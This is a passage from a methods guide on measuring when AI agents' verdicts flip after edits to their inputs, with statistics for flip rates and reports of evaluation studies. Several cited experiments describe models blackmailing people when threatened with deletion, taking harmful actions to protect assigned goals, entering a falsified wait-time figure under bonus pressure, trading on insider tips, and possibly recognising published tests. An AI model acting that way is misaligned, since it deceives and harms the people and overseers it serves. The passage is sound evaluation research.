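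Neutral edits are invariance tests, and evidential edits can be directional tests. Directional tests are very useful when nobody can put a number on the evidence. A tester may not know whether a real neighbour's report has a likelihood ratio of 3 or 6, but can still be confident that news of a quarrel between the neighbour and the acquaintance should not make a freeze *more* likely. A directional test needs only that judgment, but it is also weaker, because an agent that ignores the quarrel will pass.

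### Kinds of evidential edit

Each row below shows one change to the original bank file, in which the odd transfers and the neighbour's report support an 80% credence in theft. The threshold stays at 75%.

| Kind of edit | Example | New credence | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a fact | Delete the neighbour's report | 50% | Leave alone |
| Add a fact | A cashier notes that the acquaintance answered every question for the customer | 94% | Freeze |
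| Change a quantity | One odd transfer instead of several, for the same total | 67% | Leave alone |
| Change a source's reliability | The neighbour and the acquaintance have quarrelled | 71% | Leave alone |
| State a probability | An analyst who has read the whole file puts theft at 70% | 70% | Leave alone |
| Cancel a fact | The neighbour withdraws her report because she had the wrong house | 50% | Leave alone |
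| Change the order of arrival | The report reaches the agent before the transfers do | 80% | Freeze |

The third row assumes that a single transfer has a likelihood ratio of 2 where several had 4.

Removing a fact is different from denying it. If the tester deletes the neighbour's report, the agent's credence in theft returns to 50%. If the tester instead replaces it with a note that the bank asked the neighbour and she had noticed nothing, the note is itself evidence. She would report something in 60% of thefts and 15% of innocent cases, so she would have nothing to report in 40% of thefts and 85% of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio for her answer is therefore 0.40/0.85, or 0.47, which lowers the credence to 32%.

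Changing a quantity often changes the stakes as well as the evidence. A larger withdrawal may make theft more likely, but it also makes a missed theft worse. If a missed theft becomes as bad as a wrongful freeze, the threshold for freezing drops from 75% to 50%, and a flip could come from either the new evidence or the lower threshold. The table therefore keeps the total constant.

If the file states probabilities, the tester doesn't have to invent likelihood ratios, and the right verdict is beyond dispute. But an agent can then pass by comparing two numbers without weighing any evidence. The file must also make clear what evidence a stated probability already takes into account. An agent that starts at odds of 4 to 1 (80%) and mistakes the analyst's 70% for independent evidence would multiply its odds by 2.33 and end up at 90%, more confident of theft after hearing a lower figure.

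Cancelling a fact provides a useful check with no extra work. A file with an accusation and its full withdrawal supports the same credence as a file with neither, so both should get the same verdict. If the agent freezes the account in the first case but not the second, the withdrawn accusation is still affecting its verdict.

The order in which facts are presented should make no difference once all of them are known, because multiplying likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same product. The order of events can matter, however. If the neighbour made her report a month before the quarrel, the quarrel cannot explain the report, and the credence returns to 80%. Gardner and colleagues kept these two kinds of order apart when they edited passages about wars for a reading test. Their edits changed the facts only when they varied the dates of two events, not when they varied the order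 in which the question named the events or the passage described them.

Each edited file should contain one edit, whatever its kind, and the tester should label it before running anything. *Can We Trust Them?* (Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli, 2025) shows why. The study gave 24 models 70 ethical vignettes and four kinds of edited version, and reported that 23.61% of responses changed on average. Some edits only reworded a sentence. Others added that a company had consulted fair trade organisations, or that a planning decision fell in a period of increasing storms, which may well be good reasons to decide differently. Because the average pools all these edits, it doesn't show how much of the change was a fault.

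### Editing what an agent reads

An agent gets much of its evidence from documents, messages and its own search results, so the tester edits those. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's documents included a legal review, which revealed that its largest client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi added its concerns to the email in 65% of runs.

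The researchers first replaced the surveillance material with harmless content. Reporting fell to 0%, which confirmed that Kimi was reacting to the document. They then made narrower edits. Removing the ethical content cut reporting from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Adding a statement that investors faced no risk lowered it to 54%, and adding an assessment that the company's operations were lawful lowered it to 56%. Reporting fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of these reasons to report together.

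These verdict rates come from one case, so they measure how much each fact mattered there, not how often verdicts flip in general. Changing one fact at a time can also make a fact look irrelevant when the others are enough to support the verdict without it. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the reporting rate only from 65% to 59%, a difference that could be chance. After the researchers removed most of the other reasons for concern, including signs that the email misled investors, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. A test set should therefore include some files from which the tester has already removed the strongest evidence.

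Singh and colleagues ask how to tell what an edit changes. They removed the ethical content from their case by replacing the tracking of people with the tracking of vehicles, which could also have changed Kimi's assessment of the legal risk. To check, they had Kimi justify its changes to the email. Its reasons no longer included human rights, and the share of runs with any ethical reason fell from 84% to 26%, so the edit mostly did what they intended.

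The legal assessment was a less clean edit because the original document said nothing about legality and Kimi had often assumed that the operations were unlawful. The new text therefore contradicted an assumption instead of only adding missing information. In another scenario, where the surveillance helped a government relocate people and build infrastructure, a general assurance of lawfulness cut reporting from 62% to 33%, while an assessment that cited particular statutes cut it only to 46%. The researchers could not explain why the detailed assessment, which one would expect to be better evidence, had a smaller effect.

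Some precautions apply only to agents. If the tester edits a bank transfer in the transaction log, every message that mentions the transfer has to match, or the agent may react to the contradiction. The tester must also check that the agent opened the edited document, because a fact it never read is not part of its evidence state. An agent's prompt contains instructions as well as facts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when threatened with deletion. When they removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%. Despite its large effect, removing the instruction was not an evidential edit, because the instruction contained no information about whether blackmail was justified.

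### What counts as small

The simplest measure of an edit is word-level edit distance, the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. It is easy to compute but a poor measure of how much the edit matters. In one CheckList test, a system has to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" differ in meaning, but one of the models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested failed on 78% of such pairs.

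Log-odds measure the evidence instead. The log-odds of theft are the natural logarithm of its odds, so multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio becomes adding a number, and the size of an edit is

$$\text{size} = \left|\ln\frac{\text{odds after the edit}}{\text{odds before the edit}}\right|$$

The quarrel divides the odds by 1.6, which is a size of 0.47 in any file. But it lowers credence by 9 points in a file that starts at 80% and by only 3 points in one that starts at 94%.

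Suppose the bank asks the customer about the transfers. She confirms them 90% of the time if nobody is stealing from her, but only 10% of the time if somebody is, perhaps because the thief is standing next to her. Otherwise she denies them. Adding "The customer confirmed the transfers" to the original file lowers the credence in theft to 31%, which makes a clear case for leaving the account alone. Changing the single word "confirmed" to "denied" raises the credence to 97%, which makes a clear case for freezing the account.

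| Edit | Words changed | Change in log-odds | Relevance to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "confirmed" becomes "denied" | 1 | 4.4 | Decisive |
| Add "The neighbour and the acquaintance have quarrelled" | 7 | 0.47 | Moderate |
| Add a paragraph about the branch's new carpet | 60 | 0 | None |
| Add "She must pay for her medicine tomorrow" | 7 | 0 | High |

Log-odds leave out the effect of the detail in the last row. The customer's need for medicine doesn't change the probability that there is a thief, but it makes a wrongful freeze worse. If the harm assigned to a wrongful freeze rises from 3 to 9, the threshold rises to 90%, and the agent should no longer freeze an account when the probability of a thief is 80%. People asked how much a detail should matter would notice this, so human ratings of relevance should be used alongside the other two measures. However, raters disagree, and some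 will rate any vivid detail highly.

Few real facts come with likelihood ratios, so people must usually supply the log-odds too. One group can estimate the probability of theft from the original file and another from the edited one, so that nobody can spot the edit and guess what the tester hopes to find. Sauter and Schirmer took this precaution in a survey of 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any scenario.

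Gardner and colleagues let experts judge the distance between original and edited cases. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a tester who wants to compare flip rates should choose edits by their log-odds and also report the word counts. If the test includes both short decisive edits and long trivial ones, the tester can see whether an agent's flips depend on the evidence or merely on the amount of new text.

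### Auditing the edits

Editing by hand is slow but practical. For most of their tests, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Many testers now use a language model instead, and they need to check how often it fails to make the intended edit. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), models inserted flaws into scientific papers, and human checkers judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended but only 79.4% were minimal. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a better result for short texts. One reviewer examined 100 edits that had already passed an automatic check and found that 98 removed the intended feature and 94 left the right answer unchanged.

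Even a few mislabeled edits can distort the measured rate of unwarranted flips. If a tester labels 100 edits neutral but six of them change the right verdict, an agent that judges every file correctly will appear to make six unwarranted flips. An agent with a measured rate of 5% might then have made no unwarranted flips.

Deleting evidence can leave the rest of a document incoherent. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, had a model remove one result from each of 198 research papers. Only 102 of the removals passed automatic checks. One of the researchers then examined 20 of those without knowing how any system had scored them, and rejected six, all of which left the paper incoherent, with an empty heading, for instance, or a count of experiments that no longer added up. A bank file that still refers to "both reports" after the tester has deleted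 one would have the same fault, and an agent might freeze the account because the file looked tampered with. Yang and Wang also deleted a passage of similar length that contained no results, to control for the effect of cutting any text. A tester can do the same with an irrelevant paragraph of the bank file.

Models are also unreliable at checking whether an edit changed anything else. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made small changes of meaning in 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all", and asked four models whether each new passage kept the original meaning. When this change was the only one, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. When another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, DeepSeek wrongly approved 60 of 77. In one case it identified the change from "often" to "always", but described the change as minor and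 approved the passage. A short checklist, including qualifications, frequency and causal claims, reduced its errors to 1 in 78. The rewording itself seemed to introduce a further change of meaning in 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed.

The model should only propose a replacement for one marked phrase, and a script should insert it and confirm that every other character is the same. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) applies a similar rule, accepting only the replacement of a single value. Its checker rejects a change from "48" to "48 of her closest friends" because that also adds a fact. The editor in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) must leave even awkward phrasing alone, and it may declare an edit infeasible, which is better than forcing a bad one.

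Automatic rules can fail too. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which edits medical explanations, requires that exactly one clinical detail change. To exclude trivial edits, it also requires that the two versions share less than 75% of their distinct words. The second rule would reject the change from "confirmed" to "denied" in a bank file, because replacing one word passes only if the text has six distinct words or fewer.

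A script can confirm which words changed but not what the changes mean, so people still have to read a sample. The raters should see the two versions in random order, without the agent's verdicts or the tester's label. They should describe every difference, say which way it moves the case for a freeze, and mark anything that reads oddly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a second model for part of this job, having it describe each edit from the two texts alone, without being told the edit's effect. This is an inexpensive first pass. The second model should preferably come from a different company than the model that wrote the edits, because models from the same developer may overlook the same things.

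The most damaging mistake is to choose edits by their results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries 5 to 15 edits on a prompt to find what causes a surprising behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed two of the code's parameters. This is a good way to find a cause, but the share of edits that change the behaviour is not a flip rate, because a search for such edits will find more of them than a fair sample contains. Similarly, Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because an editor who sees a model's answers drifts towards that model's particular weaknesses.

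Auditing 20 edits is too few to rule out a substantial rate of invalid ones, even if all 20 are valid. Yang and Wang found that all 20 of the presentation edits they examined were valid, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 13.9% of such edits are invalid. To get that limit below 5%, a tester needs to audit 59 edits without finding an invalid one, and to get it below 1%, about 300.

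## Collecting verdicts and computing the flip rate

How a tester asks for a verdict can change it as much as an edit to the file does. The tester should therefore use the same question, answer options and settings for the original and edited files. This prevents differences in the question from causing flips, but the question still affects where in the range of evidence a system changes its verdict, and therefore which files flip.

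### Yes, no and the order on the page

Yes-or-no answers are easy to score but hard to interpret, because they may also reflect a preference for a particular word or position. An agent that answers "yes" to "Do you approve of freezing this account?" is approving the action, but it is also choosing the word "yes", which is often the option printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these influences. The study ran 1.35 million trials, putting 20 established moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering.

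The basic method is to ask for the same decision in two ways. An agent that favours a freeze should say "yes" to the question above and "no" to "Do you oppose freezing this account?" Let $p_+$ be the share of runs in which the agent favours a freeze when this takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the share when it takes a "no". Then

$$\text{pull towards "yes"} = p_+ - p_- \qquad \text{balanced verdict rate} = \frac{p_+ + p_-}{2}$$

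If the agent favours a freeze in 50% of runs on the first question and 80% on the second, the balanced rate is 65% and the pull is −0.3, where the minus sign means a pull towards "no". A tester who asked only one of the questions would get a result 15 points from the balanced rate.

Printing the options in both orders then separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an average pull of −0.91, close to the maximum of −1. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever option came last. With "no" printed first, the pull shrinks to −0.49 because the two effects oppose each other.

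GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, with a pull of −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label meant what and which came first. With these labels, Luna leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, the largest such effect in the study. A tester who balanced only the wording and the order would have ranked Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. More reasoning lowered Luna's lean to 0.22 but hardly changed its score on the yes/no test.

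These biases disappear on dilemmas where a model is firmly decided and are largest where it is nearly undecided, as it is in many flip-test cases. Suppose the wording of the question makes the bank's agent freeze accounts at a credence of 70% or higher, instead of 75%. The neighbour's quarrel, which lowers the credence from 80% to 71%, would no longer flip the verdict. The tester would record a missed flip and blame the agent's handling of the quarrel, even though both files came with the same question.

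Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record which side it took. The models rarely hedged, committing to one side in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. Recorders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored and never recorded opposite decisions. The decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation 0.87). The dilemmas were familiar, and each comparison used at most 18 of them, so decisions about bank files may be harder to record. Free text is still the better default. If the budget allows only short answers, the tester should use every combination of wording and order equally often, with the same mix for the original and the edited file.

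### Saying and doing

Testers also have to decide what to ask about each dilemma. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks three questions about the same dilemma: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" Only the first asks for a permissibility verdict. The last asks what the model would do, and the model's answer may not match what it actually does.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) measured the difference between stated choices and actions in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. They wrote 94 fictional scenarios in which the model could protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. When it had to answer with one of two labels, it gave the harmful one an average probability of 37.5%. When it described its next step in a sentence,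 the step was harmful 47.8% of the time. When it had to issue a tool call, a structured command that operates software, the call was harmful 73.8% of the time. The tool-call version also listed five tools to choose from, which may account for part of the increase. Even so, a tester who measured only the model's stated choices would have badly underestimated how often it acted harmfully.

A low rate of harmful action can also be misleading. In a further experiment, the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox before it could act, and it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. But it refused in only about 13%, and the other 84% ended without it doing either. Similarly, the bank's agent could run out of steps while reading the file, leaving the account open, and a careless tester would record a verdict against freezing. Runs without a verdict need to be counted separately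 for both versions of each file.

Asking an agent for its verdict and then letting it act in the same conversation is a bad idea, because a model that has just stated a verdict will mostly act on it. The tester would learn little about what the model does when nobody asks first. Jaipersaud and Creager inserted an answer into the transcript as though the model had just given it, and then told the model to act. After a harmful answer, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with only about 3% after a refusal.

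In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) collected models' judgments and actions in separate calls, using 248 scenarios. In one, a hospital administrator called Dana has to report the average wait in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on a figure below 30. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently chose the honest figure. When put in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong. This happened less often in matched versions without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap between judgment and action, but the test detected none in three other small models.

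Part of this gap may come from the format, because the models could reason before judging but had to act immediately. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced violations in both models that had the gap. But the matched versions had the same difference in format, so format alone can't explain why pressure made the gap larger.

The safest choice for a flip test is to collect the kind of output the system will produce in use, which means words for an adviser and tool calls for an agent. A tester who wants both should compute a separate flip rate for each.

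Reblitz-Richardson also cites an earlier experiment by Strakhov, in which 47.6% of 351 paired choices reversed between judging a dilemma and acting in it. Strakhov sampled one answer in each role, at a fairly random sampling setting, and never measured how often answers reversed when the role stayed the same. The 47.6% therefore mixes the effect of the role with chance.

### Token probabilities and temperature

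With some models, the tester can read the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the answer is a single token, such as A for "freeze" and B for "leave alone", one call gives the verdict rate without sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this wherever possible. It works only if the model answers without reasoning first, because after reasoning the probabilities depend on what the model happened to write. The labels must also together hold most of the probability. Reblitz-Richardson, who used this method for some comparisons, required at least half, since otherwise the model is not really choosing between the options. For an agent that reads files and reasons about them, the tester has to sample whole runs.

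Temperature controls how random the model's draws are. At zero, the model always takes the option with the most weight. Miller advises against using zero to reduce noise, unless the system will run at zero in use. For example, an agent that answers in a single token might freeze an account in 51% of ordinary runs before an edit and 49% after it. At zero, it would always freeze the account before the edit and never after, so a two-point change would become a complete flip. If the edit instead lowered the rate from 90% to 60%, the agent would freeze the account both times, and the test would miss a 30-point change.

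The best evidence on how much temperature matters comes from an experiment by Libert and colleagues at the Aithos Research Foundation. They used a well-known scenario in which a model works as a trading agent, receives a tip about a coming merger and has to decide whether to trade on it illegally. They ran each of seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small 3.2 stayed between 59% and 76% at all temperatures, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at about zero. A violation rate measured at one temperature may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's rate at another.

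Libert and colleagues also repeated the batches of 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature, and the rates varied by 3 to 10 points. Random draws alone produce variation of this size. At a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest of six such batches differ by about 7 points on average. Surprisingly, lower temperatures didn't reduce the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and agents still failed on some runs of tasks they had solved on others. The remaining randomness comes from how servers run the model, for example from rounding errors that depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Testers should therefore measure self-disagreement even at temperature zero.

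In a second experiment, with the temperature fixed at 0.7, Libert and colleagues changed surface features of the scenario: names, formatting, tool names and wording. They again ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B never broke the law in some versions and did so in 88.7% of runs in another. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 71.3 points for Mistral, 70.7 for DeepSeek and 48.7 for Qwen. Chance alone would produce a gap of only about 12 points across a few dozen versions. Rewording had by far the largest effect, though not every rewrite was strictly neutral. One changed "a reliable source" of a tip to "a contact", which weakens the evidence. But Llama's rate also changed significantly when only the company's name changed, which is hard to justify.

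The three models that had refused at every temperature also refused in all 27,000 of their runs on edited versions. These models may be robust, or they may have learned to recognise a published test. Libert and colleagues' data are consistent with both explanations.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding cases, prompt variants and repeated runs reduces the noise from each, but does not reduce the effects of the temperature and the scoring method. A tester should fix both at the settings used in practice or report separate results for several settings.

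### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a system calls the original case permissible with probability *q* and the edited case with probability *r*. If the tester runs each version once, the verdicts differ when the first is "permissible" and the second is not, or the other way round. The chance of this is

$$q(1-r) + r(1-q)$$

Some of these flips would have happened without any edit. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and two runs on the edited case with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). The average of these self-disagreement rates is *q*(1 − *q*) + *r*(1 − *r*). Subtracting it leaves a simple remainder:

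$$\big[q(1-r) + r(1-q)\big] - \big[q(1-q) + r(1-r)\big] = (q-r)^2$$

The remainder, or excess flip rate, is zero when the edit doesn't change the verdict rate and 100% when it changes the verdict from always "permissible" to always "impermissible".

With *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, single runs differ 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the time. The two self-disagreement rates are 18% and 48%, which average 33%. The excess is 9 percentage points, so more than three quarters of the apparent flips are noise. The most common verdict is "permissible" in both versions, so it doesn't flip.

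Squaring makes moderate changes in the verdict rate look small, so a fall of 30 points gives an excess of only 9%. To return to the original scale, the tester can average the excess over all cases and take the square root. This gives a typical size for the change in verdict rate (its root mean square), which here is √0.09, or 30 points.

In practice *q* and *r* are unknown, and plugging in observed rates overstates the excess. With ten runs on each version, the squared difference between the observed rates averages 12.3% in this example instead of 9%, because chance pushes the observed rates apart. Counting pairs of runs avoids the error. Suppose the system says "permissible" in 9 of 10 runs on the original and in 6 of 10 on the edited case:

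- Of the 100 ways to pair an original run with an edited run, 42 disagree, or 42%.
- Of the 45 pairs of original runs, 9 disagree, or 20%.
- Of the 45 pairs of edited runs, 24 disagree, or 53.3%.

The estimated excess is 42% minus the average of 20% and 53.3%, which is 5.3 percentage points. The estimate for a single case is rough and can be negative, but the errors cancel out over many cases. The tester should keep the negative values when averaging, because replacing them with zero would push the average up again.

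All of this assumes that runs are independent and treats everything that varies between them as noise. If the tester shuffles the answer options on every run, for example, the effect of their order counts as self-disagreement.

### Three ways to count

A tester can compare single runs, compare the majority verdicts over many runs, or report how far the verdict rate moved. They often disagree:

| "Permissible" before and after the edit | Single-run flip rate | Average self-disagreement | Excess | Does the majority flip? | Change in verdict rate |
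|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 42% | 33% | 9% | No | 30 points |
| 55% and 45% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1% | Yes | 10 points |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | Tie | 0 points |
| 95% and 5% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81% | Yes | 90 points |

The single-run rate describes what a customer faces if the agent handles each file once. It is the right measure of how often two nearly identical customers get different treatment for any reason, but a poor measure of an edit's effect, because an agent that decided by coin toss would flip its verdict 50% of the time regardless of the edit.

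Majority verdicts remove much of the noise but discard the size of the change. If the share of runs giving a particular verdict falls from 55% to 45%, that counts as a flip, but a fall from 90% to 60% does not. The majority is also unreliable with few runs. In the second case, taking the majority of three runs on each version will produce a reported flip 36% of the time, although the underlying majority is the same. Fifteen runs per version reduce this to 21%, and about a hundred reduce it to 2%. The majority makes most sense for a system that takes a vote among several runs before it acts.

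The change in verdict rate is the most informative of the three measures, and its sign shows whether the verdict moved in the same direction as the evidence. Measuring it requires repeated runs or token probabilities. Each case's change should stay separate until the end, because if half the cases move up by 20 points and half move down by 20, the average change is zero.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. In a small pilot, Liang gave four models 50 invented dilemmas, each with five changes in presentation that left the facts and options the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped its verdict in only 1.2% of comparisons, against 29.2% for SmolLM2-360M, a very small open model. But Gemini was about four times less stable when measured by how far the answer probabilities moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This is probably because the small model was close to 50% on many dilemmas,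 where a tiny shift is enough to change the answer, while Gemini's larger shifts mostly stayed on one side of 50%.

Published work on agents often reports consistency instead of self-disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets of agent tasks and scored each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The same score works for verdicts if *p* is the verdict rate. It is 1 when every run agrees and 0 when the runs split evenly. Since the self-disagreement rate is *d* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

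$$(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p) = 1 - 2d$$

A verdict rate of 90% thus gives a consistency of 0.64 and a self-disagreement of 18%. Testers can use this conversion to compare a new result with published scores, but scores from only a few runs are biased upward. An agent that decides by coin toss should score 0, yet with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance moves the observed share away from one half. Rabanser and colleagues found that even recent models were only modestly consistent, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

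### How uncertain the rate is

Suppose a tester runs 200 unrelated files once in each version and 20 pairs flip. The flip rate is 10%, but another 200 files would give a somewhat different rate. The usual 95% interval, 10% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when no pairs flip, because it gives an interval of zero width.

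They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in *n* cases and *z* = 1.96 is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 20 of 200 cases flip, the 95% Wilson interval for the flip rate runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. If none of 50 cases flip, it runs from 0 to 7.1%, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in 14.

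The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the tester made the 200 pairs by editing 20 customers' files in ten ways each, an agent that is unsure about one customer may flip on most of that customer's edits. Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group. With ten edits per file and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 pairs are worth only about 54 independent ones. The interval widens to between 4.5% and 20.8%.

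The correlation varies greatly between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from shared templates, but at only 0.037 for programming tasks from shared code repositories. On the mathematics test, scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Bank files that differ only in names and amounts are probably more like the mathematics problems.

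The standard correction is to compute the uncertainty from whole groups. One simple way is the bootstrap, which involves drawing scenarios at random from the test set, with replacement, keeping all of each scenario's edits and runs, and recomputing the flip rate. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The bootstrap also works for the excess flip rate, which the Wilson formula does not cover. But it needs enough groups. With ten templates, Qiu's bootstrap intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

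Repeated runs of the same case also can't be counted as new cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined models that judged the same item ten times and found that treating the ten judgments as independent typically makes the standard error 2.7 times too small. For the most repetitive model, either ten or twenty judgments carried as much information as 1.12 independent ones.

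### How many cases and how many repeats

A tester needs about 380 independent scenarios to estimate a flip rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points, and about 860 to estimate it to within 2. If the scenarios come in groups, the tester multiplies these numbers by the design effect, which depends on the correlation within groups. The tester can estimate that correlation from a small pilot or from earlier systems' results on the same files.

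Whether to spend the budget on more cases or more runs depends on the measure. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Most models either always solved a problem or always failed it, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. They recommend two or three runs in a pilot to measure how much the model varies, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. This works well for a single-run flip rate on mostly clear-cut files. Verdicts on files near the threshold vary more from run to run, so repeats help more there.

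Estimating the excess flip rate requires repeated runs, and more than two per version is better. Suppose an edit lowers the verdict rate from 90% to 60% in half the files and leaves it at 90% in the rest. With 2,000 runs, you could run each version of 500 files twice or each version of 200 files five times. The second plan has a smaller standard error, about 1.0 percentage point instead of 1.3, and needs 300 fewer files to write and audit. Running each version of 100 files ten times would be about as accurate as the second plan, but would leave fewer files for finding out which kinds of edit cause excess flips.

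Comparing two systems takes more files than measuring the flip rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 10% and 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 680 files for each system if the two are tested on different files. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, since the same questions tend to be hard for different systems. If 5% of the files flip for both systems, 5% flip only for the system with the lower rate and 10% flip only for the other, about 460 shared files are enough.

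## Testing with edits that should not matter

Suppose a tester adds the neighbour's quarrel to 200 bank files and the agent's verdict flips in 20% of them. When the tester reruns the original files, 5% flip. The quarrel may not account for all of the other 15 points, because the edit also made each file a sentence longer and moved the later evidence further down the page. To measure that effect, the tester replaces the quarrel with a sentence of the same length about the branch's new carpet. If 12% of verdicts now flip, about 7 points come from disturbing the text and about 8 from the quarrel.

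The subtraction is rough, since one file can flip for both reasons, but without the carpet sentence as a control, the tester would have attributed nearly twice as many flips to the evidence. The tester needs to make the neutral edits in the same files as the evidential ones, because files near the threshold flip more easily. The tester should also record the direction of each flip. If the carpet sentence moves more verdicts one way than the other, adding text is enough to bias the agent.

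### Eleven edits to 2,939 quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva effectively built a very large control set. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum dated January to March 2025, recent enough that the models were less likely to have trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven edited versions of each post, and four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on them.

| Edit | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
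|---|---|---|
| **Surface edits** | | **7.5%** |
| Change a trivial detail | A conversation now takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Remove a sentence | The narrator's height and weight disappear | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| **Persuasion cues** | | **10.8%** |
| Friends support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
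| The narrator feels guilty | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| The other person has a bad habit | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |
| The narrator denies fault | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Friends criticise the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| The narrator has a bad habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
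| **Point of view** | | **24.3%** |
| Retell in the first person, without Reddit's jargon | "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | "The main person" did this or that | 27.3% |

Across all eleven edits, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. In 58% of the flips, the narrator went from blamed to blameless or the reverse. This share was 28% for GPT-4.1, whose flips were mostly between neighbouring verdicts, and 78% for Qwen2.5-72B.

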